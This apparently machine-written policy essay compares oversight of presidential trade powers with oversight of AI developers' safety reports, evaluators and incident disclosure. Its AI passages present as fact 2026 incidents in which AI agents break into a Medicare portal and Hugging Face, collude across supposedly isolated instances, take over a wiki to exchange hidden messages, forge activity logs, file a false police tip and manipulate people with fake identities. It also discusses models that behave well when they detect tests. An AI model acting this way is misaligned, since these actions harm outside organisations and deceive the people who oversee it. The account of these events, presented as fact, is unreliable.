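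Congress might have done better to suspend the power to restrict car imports until the department published its report. Trump could still have claimed privilege, but he would have had to give up the tariff, at least temporarily, to keep the report secret. Congress had some leverage to get such a clause because he wanted the rest of the spending law.

### How much an interested party's report can convey

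Even when a President reports on time, Congress must decide how much to believe. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how little such a report may convey. In their model, the delegate knows a fact and can say anything about it, true or false, without penalty. The principal hears the message and makes the decision itself.

In the earlier delegation model, the right tariff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the President wants a tariff 0.2 higher than the right one. Congress cannot trust an exact figure from the President, who always gains by inflating it. If Congress believed any number it heard, a President who knew that the right tariff was 0.5 would report 0.7. If Congress learned to subtract 0.2, the President would report 0.9 to still get 0.7.

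A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the President says only "low" or "high", meaning that the right tariff is below or above a dividing point, x. Congress does best to choose the middle of the range it hears, which is x/2 after "low" and (1 + x)/2 after "high". When the right tariff is exactly x, the President must like these two choices equally. Otherwise a President with a right tariff just to one side of x would gain by using the wrong word. The President's preferred tariff at that point, x + 0.2, must therefore be halfway between the two choices:

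x + 0.2 = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = 1/4 + x/2

This gives x = 0.1. Congress chooses 0.05 after "low" and 0.55 after "high". At the dividing point the President wants 0.3, which is 0.25 from both choices, so the President has no reason to prefer either word.

If the right tariff lies in a range of length L and Congress chooses the middle, the average squared error is L²/12. The right tariff falls in that range with probability L, so the range adds L³/12 to the expected loss. The total for the two ranges is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 = 0.73/12, or about 0.061, which is lower than the 0.083 from guessing without a report. But the President says "high" 90% of the time, and Congress then knows only that the right tariff is above 0.1.

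The President cannot make the report more precise by adding a third word. The same condition applies at each dividing point, so each range must be 0.8 longer than the one below it (four times the bias). Three ranges would need a total length of at least 0 + 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4, but the whole scale is only 1 long.

The dividing point between the two messages, "low" and "high", is 0.5 − 2b, where b is the President's bias. It reaches zero when the bias is 0.25, leaving no facts for which the President would say "low". With a larger bias, the President would say "high" whatever the facts were, so Congress would learn nothing from the message.

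| President's bias | Dividing point | Loss if Congress decides after the report | Loss if the President has a free hand | Loss if the President chooses under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

With a bias of 0.2, Congress's expected loss is 0.061 if it decides after the report and 0.040 if it gives the President a free hand. The free hand does better because it uses everything the President knows, and a President who must persuade Congress can pass on very little of that. With two messages, the expected loss is b² + 1/48, which always exceeds the free-hand loss of b² by about 0.021. A smaller bias allows more messages, but the report still never does better than a free hand. Congress should take back the decision if the bias is above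 about 0.29, but at that level the report is useless.

One document TPA-2015 requires comes close to this kind of report. With each bill, the President must submit a statement "asserting that the agreement makes progress" towards Congress's objectives. Any President who wanted the bill passed would assert this, so Congress learns almost nothing from the assertion. The model leaves out that a real USTR also has a reputation to protect and may need the same committees' help with the next agreement. These concerns should make outright falsehoods rarer, though they do less to prevent overly optimistic claims.

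### Claims that Congress can check

The result is very different if Congress can check what the President says. In separate 1981 articles, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied people who could withhold a fact but not misstate it. Suppose, similarly, that the President can either prove what the right tariff is or stay silent.

Suppose Congress sets a tariff of 0.5 when the President stays silent. A President who proves the truth gets a tariff 0.2 below what they want, so silence is attractive only when the right tariff is between 0.1 and 0.5. Below 0.1, a tariff of 0.5 is too high even for the President, and above 0.5, proving the truth brings a higher tariff. The average right tariff among silent Presidents is then 0.3, so Congress should respond to silence with 0.3. Then only Presidents with a right tariff below 0.3 stay silent, and their average is 0.15. Congress lowers its response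 again, fewer Presidents stay silent, and this continues until silence brings a tariff of zero. Every President with a right tariff above zero then does better by proving it, so Congress learns the truth and its loss falls from 0.061 to zero.

This happens only if Congress knows that the President has the evidence and Congress can act on its suspicion. In the car case, Congress knew that the report existed, and Toomey suspected that it was weak. But Section 232 leaves the decision to the President, who could keep the report secret and still threaten a tariff. Under TPA, Congress still has to vote, so suspicious legislators can reject what the President wants.

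Congress also cannot assume the worst about missing evidence if it thinks the President may be withholding it to protect a negotiation. The Office of Legal Counsel gave this explanation in 2020, and it may have been partly true. Congress could let members read the document in private, as TPA-2015 already does for classified negotiating papers. Members would then know whether the President was keeping it secret to protect a bargaining position or to hide a poor argument.

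The most useful TPA documents are those that outsiders can check. Lawyers can compare an agreement's text with existing statutes and find changes missing from the President's list. Economists can question the Commission's estimate because it must describe the methods behind other published estimates and explain where they disagree with its own. The Commission's members also have less stake in the agreement's passage than a negotiator does. But the Commission studied the original USMCA, so its report did not cover the changes that the governments made eight months later.

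### Inspection and complaints

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for Congress to supervise the executive, which they called "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In police patrols, legislators and their staff examine a sample of the executive's work for problems. With fire alarms, Congress gives affected people the information, rights and procedures they need to complain, and investigates when they do.

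McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on complaints usually suits legislators better than patrols do. On patrol, legislators spend much of their time on decisions that trouble nobody and can miss the ones that do, while a complaint comes from someone who already knows what went wrong. Legislators can also claim credit for helping that person. McCubbins and Schwartz were responding to critics who saw few patrols and concluded that Congress had neglected its job.

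Trade law uses both methods but relies mainly on complaints. Inspection includes the International Trade Commission's studies, the presence of committee staff at negotiations, and the six-monthly reviews of national emergencies that Congress neglected for decades. For complaints, trade law has a large network of advisers from outside government. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service described a network with a 30-member committee at the top, several policy committees on subjects such as labour and the environment, and 17 sector committees, 16 of them industrial. Under TPA-2015, these advisers must report on an agreement within 30 days of the President's notice of intention to sign, while the governments can still change the text.

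These advisers have their own interests, so Crawford and Sobel's problem applies to them too. A steelmaker on a committee will probably exaggerate the harm from imported steel. But a manufacturer that buys steel has the opposite interest, and each has reason to point out the other's errors. Congress can learn more from two well-informed advisers with opposing interests than from either alone, provided both have committee seats.

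Shoppers are less likely than industries to complain about a tariff, because each loses only a little from it. Congress needs inspection most when harm is spread this thinly. The Commission partly meets that need for agreements under TPA, because it must assess their effect on consumers. Section 232 requires no such study before the President imposes a tariff.

Complaints also come too late, or fail to address the executive's actual reasons, if the executive keeps the important facts secret. Under TPA-2015, a company has at least 60 days to read an agreement and warn its representatives before the President signs. In 2019, carmakers knew a tariff might be coming and objected loudly, but they could not dispute the department's argument about foreign-owned factories until it published the report two years later.

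## Reports on AI safety decisions and who can check them

A President who reports badly on a trade agreement can lose a vote in Congress that the agreement needs. An AI developer reports on safety to its own directors and the public, but neither has to vote before most models go on sale. California and the European Union now require some filings, and New York is due to follow in January 2027. The most detailed reports are still voluntary, and companies write them about their own decisions.

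### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic published the first of its Risk Reports in February 2026 and another in August. Under Anthropic's policy, each report describes the company's models as they stood on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every model publicly available on that date. It also covers any internal model that does large-scale research entirely on its own, or that Anthropic decides poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

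For each threat, such as biological weapons or an AI system that sabotages its developer's work, Anthropic must report its test results, the safeguards in use and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose where its practice departed from the safeguards in the previous report. Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers, wrote in March that no other leading developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to go ahead.

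Anthropic disclosed in its August report that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the gap in its filters. But the gap was still open when the company published its February report, and outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering it.

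Anthropic may cut material from the public version to obey the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous details from people who could misuse them. It must disclose each cut and try to give a brief reason. In the February report's table of contents, Anthropic replaced one appendix's title with "Appendix redacted", so readers knew an appendix was missing but not what it was about. Until July, all regular staff were entitled to the full text. Now Anthropic must give it to at least 200 employees, and other regular staff get a version with minimal cuts. The change is understandable because the company has grown and some of the material is highly sensitive, but it leaves fewer people able to object if a cut conceals something important.

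Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work for that officer. Anthropic must investigate, and must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it does not have to tell the public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This audit does not cover the quality of the company's judgements, so Anthropic could pass it even if a report it completed on time reached the wrong conclusion.

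The policy sets no penalty for a late or missing report. In a 2024 update, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it relaxed the deadline in the same update. A President who missed a deadline under Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) could not relax it without Congress.

### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". The second condition is easy to meet. A public version counts as significantly redacted if its readers cannot meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions, and any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that this is the case.

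The first condition is much harder to meet. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI systems are doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if models' effective computing power normally grew 9-fold each year, it would have to grow 81-fold. In July Anthropic clarified that this second test is not met if AI systems merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so nobody outside the company can start a compulsory review.

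The trust can request a review even if neither condition is met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that it had not done so for the August report and thought that it should next time. So far, Anthropic has mostly invited reviews that its policy did not require.

In a full review, outside reviewers see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its evidence, reasoning and redactions. The reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also may not be family members, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers' income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

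### What the reviewers disputed

METR has done most of the published reviews.

| What METR reviewed | Published | What METR could see | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 March 2026 | Unredacted report and other materials | The model may behave better when it recognises a test |
| Automated research, February Risk Report | 8 May 2026 | Passages cut from the public version, an internal review and answers to questions | The evidence did not adequately support the conclusion |
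| Misalignment, August Risk Report | 20 October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Weaknesses in the methodology |
| Automated research, August Risk Report | 5 November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The criticism in March was about the alignment tests, in which researchers look for signs that a model would deceive or sabotage its developer. METR (2026) pointed out that a model aware of being tested might hide those signs.

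In May, METR (2026) was more critical. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and it faulted a survey of Anthropic's own staff. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had read five passages missing from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the criticism. Even a reviewer with no power over a model can therefore get a developer to correct its argument.

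The terms were different for the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the report to work from when they wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no cuts, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing its comments. METR got much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If METR and Anthropic can disagree about an early warning, they could also disagree about whether a model is "highly capable", and under the policy only Anthropic's view counts on that question.

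METR's reviews came 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published the report on 14 August. This was not necessarily a breach, because the 30-day period runs from when reviewers receive a report. But the November review assessed models as they were on 15 July, 113 days earlier. Directors who waited for it would not have learned until November that a warning threshold might have been crossed by July.

On the same day as its last review, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic, wanting to avoid helping its competitors, cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was allowed to say how far its conclusions depended on the missing material, and it listed the evidence it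 could and could not discuss. Much of what it had seen was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

This left readers worse off than in the spring, when METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions except what METR noted in the text. As evaluators learn more about a company's most valuable research, they will probably be able to publish a smaller share of what they know. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the company's, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

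### How independent the evaluators are

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic began giving METR this access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

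Evaluators need to be inside the company because the final model is only part of the danger. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. An evaluator also needs to see which internal systems a company monitors and how its staff respond to an alarm. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in it because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator.

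The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's ban on reviewers who are relatives or housemates of its staff does not cover friends or people who share an office.

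METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, which partly answers the charge about social ties. It has also agreed that the risk was low, and an outsider cannot tell whether a reviewer with weaker ties to Anthropic would have agreed. The objection about revocable access is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor for writing a harsh report, and the President cannot close the International Trade Commission for finding that an industry has not been injured. But Anthropic could let METR's access end, although doing so after a critical report would be embarrassing.

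OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge of the same employee-level access that Anthropic had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a weaker commitment, which companies made in an accord with the White House, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

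### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act is similar, after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated when she signed it that December. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to meet their compulsory duties under the AI Act.

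| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main filings | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Safety framework and incident reports | Safety framework and a report on each of the riskiest models |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
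| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | European Commission can impose fines from August 2026 |

Williams and Freund think that Risk Reports contain broadly the information that California and the EU expect. The information goes to different readers, though. In California, the quarterly summaries and incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests. The office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until January 2027, so in early December 2026 the public could not yet tell whether regulators were acting on what they received. California did sue OpenAI in November, but over an attack that had been public knowledge for months.

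SB 53 also allows the attorney general to fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, so it matters which promises a developer puts there. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that it contains no binding terms on the use of models inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts Amodei's reply that Anthropic needed the flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could probably break a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, such as giving 200 employees the full Risk Report, without being fined. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a dishonest Risk Report could still be illegal.

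### The incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to the November Information Age article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

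The American laws would probably not have shortened this delay. SB 53 limits "critical safety incidents" to cases such as a developer losing control of a model and someone being killed or injured as a result, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A breach with minor effects is unlikely to qualify. Even if this breach had qualified, the law would have required OpenAI to tell California, but not the organisation that its agent broke into.

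OpenAI has voluntarily disclosed many incidents. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month. Outsiders can't tell from the number alone whether OpenAI is unusually open or has unusually many incidents. OpenAI also appears to have been slow to disclose at least one of them. Glyn Moody wrote on Techdirt in September that the company had apparently known for months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages.

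On 9 October Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models, which its *Alignment* page describes as examples from evaluations and internal use. In one case, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July. Police marked the tip as spam and, according to Fortune and The Business Times, called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

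Part of that delay passed before anybody at Anthropic noticed the tip. A legal deadline that starts on discovery, like the one in SB 53, cannot shorten this part, and a company that does little monitoring may never trigger the deadline. The law therefore also needs to require companies to keep records of what agents do and search them regularly. Anthropic plans to record and analyse all critical AI development work, but its policy ties that plan to when models can automate research.

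An outside investigation can add much to a company's own account. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and the research group Redwood investigated separately. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found OpenAI's report disappointing because it mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. METR's account alarmed him far more. OpenAI's report also included useful plans for better supervision and incident response, which only the company could supply.

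Any duty to report incidents should cover the organisations that test AI models as well as those that build them, because incidents can also happen during testing. In cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, for example, agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. The institute published a report about it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who can tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

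OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

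Outsiders cannot tell which account is true without seeing what the researchers shared and what rules applied. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and staff who work with evaluators might disclose more than they should. But if other employees conclude that they could be fired for misjudging a conversation with METR, they will say less to evaluators, whichever account is true. OpenAI's agreement with METR and the other assessors came 38 days after the announcement.

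The law offers these employees limited help. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks when they take certain concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to address them, but not when they take those concerns to an outside evaluator. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, but that promise does not determine what confidential information they may give to METR. A developer could solve much of the problem by listing in advance what employees may discuss with evaluators and letting the evaluators keep their sources confidential.

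### What an outsider can check

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims. An evaluator with enough access could test some of them. For example, Anthropic relies on automated systems that review what its models do inside the company. An evaluator could count how many deployments these systems cover, then plant examples of bad behaviour and see how many the systems catch. A member of the public can check little more than whether the argument is consistent.

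Even people with full access must use judgement to assess some other claims. One such claim is that undetected, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this partly on its experience with earlier models, but a new model may differ from them in ways nobody has thought to test. Another claim is that Anthropic has considered enough threats. An evaluator can disprove this by finding a threat that Anthropic missed, but cannot confirm it.

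Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising outside assessments around specific safety claims, which evaluators would publicly verify or refute. It warns that evaluators will achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings do not influence decisions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for this kind of auditing, because companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore argues that developers should publish more of the underlying evidence, so that other researchers can work out what the standards should be.

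Cotra's objection is strongest for claims about a model's motives and much weaker for claims about a company's conduct. For example, an evaluator with access to the logs could have established months before Anthropic did whether filters ran on contractors' conversations. Claims about conduct therefore seem a good place to start claim-based assessment. Developers may choose narrow claims they know they can prove, so evaluators should choose some of the claims themselves.

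### A penalty for late or missing reports

SB 53's fines are a weak incentive for large AI developers. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum is at least 3%.

Suppose that reporting an incident promptly would delay a launch by two weeks and cost the company $20 million. Its managers think a concealed incident has a 50% chance of becoming public. A $1 million fine for concealment then has an expected cost of only $500,000. For reporting to cost less than concealment, the fine must exceed $40 million ($20 million divided by 50%).

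Under TPA, the President faces a different penalty, the loss of a quick vote. Anthropic usually uses a quick procedure too, in which its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve models and tell the board afterwards. The board could make this procedure conditional on reporting. If a Risk Report, an outside review or notice of an incident was overdue, the next model would need advance approval from both the board and the trust. If that delayed the launch by six weeks at $10 million a week, the expected cost of concealment would be $30 million, more than the $20 million the managers hoped to save. Unlike a fixed fine, this cost would also rise with the value of the model.

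The penalty for a missing Risk Report could apply automatically the day after the deadline, because no investigation is needed. Penalizing the company for concealing an incident requires a finding that it did so. The trust or an outside evaluator should make that finding, because managers would rarely rule against themselves. In Congress, the President's allies on the trade committees can block the equivalent finding.

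A large penalty could also discourage a company from looking for incidents. To avoid this, the board could exempt incidents that the company finds and reports within a set time, and penalize only those that outsiders discover first or that managers knew about and did not report. Under this rule, Anthropic would have faced no penalty for promptly reporting that its filters had been off, but might have lost its quick procedure if a contractor had revealed the problem first.

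TPA's rule that hidden side deals have no legal force suggests a further penalty. Approval of a model could cover only the uses and incidents that managers disclosed in their application. If an evaluator later found a serious incident that the managers had left out, the approval would end, and they would have to reapply with the full facts.

### Evidence produced by AI systems

All these penalties depend on managers knowing what happened, and managers may soon rely on AI systems for much of that knowledge. When Calvin criticized Anthropic, he cited a figure that Claude already "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. In one section of the August Risk Report, Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk, which comes partly from Claude models.

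Claude's review can be useful where a reader can check its reasoning, for example if it finds a contradiction that Anthropic's staff missed. A favourable verdict is much weaker evidence, because a misaligned model would have reason to give one. In the reporting model, Congress knew which way the President was biased, whereas a developer does not know whether its AI model is biased, or in which direction.

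Even a test that humans design can lose its value if the model recognises it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and has a test that catches 90% of misaligned models and passes every sound one. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or about 1.1%. Now suppose that half of misaligned models recognise the test and behave well. The test then catches only 45% of misaligned models, and the chance of misalignment after a pass is 0.055/(0.055 + 0.90), or about 5.8%. If every misaligned model does this, the developer learns nothing from a pass, and the chance stays at 10%.

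The argument that Congress can draw conclusions from a President's silence also fails for AI safety decisions, because it assumes that a delegate can withhold evidence but not forge it. AI systems can forge evidence, as OpenAI's agents did with their activity logs, and managers could then send the board a false report in good faith.

In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers apply very high standards of evidence when AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that they examine whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it if other developers do not.

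Evaluators could repeat some of the AI systems' work by hand. Suppose a Risk Report draws on 200 analyses by AI systems, and a model has distorted 10 of them. If humans redo 20 at random, and can recognise a distorted one, they have about a 66% chance of finding at least one. Redoing 50 raises the chance to about 95%. But if the model has distorted only the analysis that matters most, a random sample of 50 has a 25% chance of including it. Evaluators should therefore redo the few analyses that would change the conclusion if they were wrong, and sample the rest at random.

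## How delegates avoid the conditions set for them

A delegate can avoid the conditions on one power, without breaking them, by using another. Between February 2025 and July 2026, President Trump taxed imports from nearly every country under three laws. He moved to the second when the Supreme Court stopped him from using the first, and to the third when his authority under the second expired. AI developers have similar choices. They can keep a model for their own use, which a rule about releasing models doesn't cover, and they can rewrite their own policies.

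### The emergency tariffs of 2025

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) applies when a President has declared a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. It lets the President block, prohibit or "regulate" imports, but it does not mention tariffs and so lacks the limits Congress usually puts on tariff powers, such as an investigation or a maximum rate. Its only time limit is that the emergency must be renewed each year. No President had used it to impose a tariff before 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

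On 1 February 2025 Trump announced tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China, citing drug trafficking. On 2 April he declared a second emergency over the trade deficit and announced tariffs of at least 10% on almost all trading partners. The rates then changed quickly. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) recounts that he raised the second tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day to 125%. With the drug tariff added, most Chinese goods faced a 145% tariff.

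Under Section 232, Trump would have needed an investigation of each product, and under Section 122 he could not have set tariffs above 15%. Small businesses and 12 states sued and won in the Court of International Trade and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. The courts left the tariffs in force while the government appealed.

### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

The Supreme Court ruled six to three against the tariffs on 20 February 2026. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing, and that the government could not name a statute in which it does. Regulating is one of nine things IEEPA lets a President do to imports, and none of the other eight raises revenue. The same clause covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

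The government argued that a President who may ban imports may also take the milder step of taxing them. The majority answered that a tariff is different in kind because it takes money from American importers for the Treasury.

Three of the six justices, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for a step of great economic or political importance. The other three, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough.

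Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that people had understood since the country's founding that the power to "regulate" foreign commerce included tariffs. He also pointed out that Congress passed IEEPA two years after an appeals court had read the same words in an older law to allow some tariffs. This second point is serious, but the appeals court had expressly limited its decision. The limits Congress put on Section 122 in 1974 would also have meant little if IEEPA, passed three years later, let a President impose any tariff for any length of time by declaring an emergency.

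Kavanaugh predicted that the ruling might not constrain Presidents much, because other laws could support most of the same tariffs with a few more procedural steps. The majority had decided only what IEEPA allowed, and it contrasted that law with Section 232, which refers to duties and gives the President wide discretion.

Because of the ruling, the administration had to start paying refunds to importers, who sought almost $170 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Appeals Latest Legal Setback to His Tariff Regime Rollout*. The trade court ordered refunds for everyone who had paid the tariffs. The government is contesting that order, arguing that courts may not grant universal relief, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*.

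### The 150-day tariff

On the day of the ruling, Trump signed a proclamation under Section 122, which no President had used before. It imposed a 10% tariff on imports from around the world, and the law's 150-day limit ran out on 24 July.

Businesses and states sued again, this time over whether the condition for using Section 122 had been met. The section requires a large and serious balance-of-payments deficit, and the administration argued that the trade deficit, the gap between what the country buys abroad and what it sells there, qualified. On 7 May the trade court rejected that argument by two votes to one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *trade court rules against section 122 tariffs* quotes the majority's finding that the President had failed to identify such deficits "within the meaning of Section 122 as it was enacted in 1974". He had instead pointed to several other deficits, including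 those on trade and the current account.

The ruling covered only the importers who had sued and the state of Washington, so all other importers kept paying the tariff (Akers, Childress and colleagues, *U.S. Court of International Trade Invalidates the Administration's Section 122 Tariffs*, 2026). In June the Federal Circuit let the government keep collecting the tariff during the appeal and said the government's case was "likely to succeed on the merits" (Associated Press, *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs*, 2026).

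The trade court ruled on day 72, and the tariff expired on day 150. The appeal was still pending in September, and because the tariff has expired, the case is now mostly about refunds. The short time limit protected importers from a permanent tariff, but it also meant the tariff could stay in force for its full term before the courts finished reviewing it.

### The forced-labour tariffs

The administration used those 150 days to prepare a replacement. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the USTR opened two investigations under Section 301. One was into whether 16 trading partners were overproducing goods, and the other into whether 60 were doing enough to keep out goods made with forced labour (JURIST, *US court invalidates Trump’s 10 percent global tariff for three plaintiffs*, 2026). In May, Ryan Majerus, a former Commerce Department official, predicted that permanent Section 301 tariffs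 would probably be in place when the temporary ones ended (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Trade Court Rules Trump Tariffs Illegal, but Issues Narrow Block*, 2026).

He was right to the day. On 23 July the administration announced tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on the 60 partners, which supply 99% of American imports. They took effect at 12:01 the next morning, as the old tariff expired. Wiseman and Anderson (2026) report in *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* that the administration exempted oil, gas, fertiliser and goods that qualify as duty-free under the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico.

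The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, argued that the United States had banned imports made with forced labour for nearly a century and that it was "well past time" for other countries to do the same. Richard Neal, the senior Democrat on the House Ways and Means Committee, called this justification "too convenient to be taken seriously" and the tariffs a "pretext". Brazil called the tariffs arbitrary and planned to complain to the World Trade Organization. Human rights advocates told Wiseman and Anderson that it was reasonable to doubt the motive, but that the tariffs might still reduce forced labour.

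The rates support Neal more than Greer. After the administration proposed the tariffs in June, some countries tightened their enforcement and earned a lower rate, so the threat had some effect on policy. India's rate fell from 12.5% to 10%. But a country that improved still paid 10%, the same as under the expired tariff. If forced labour had been the main concern, one would expect countries with good enforcement to pay much less than the others.

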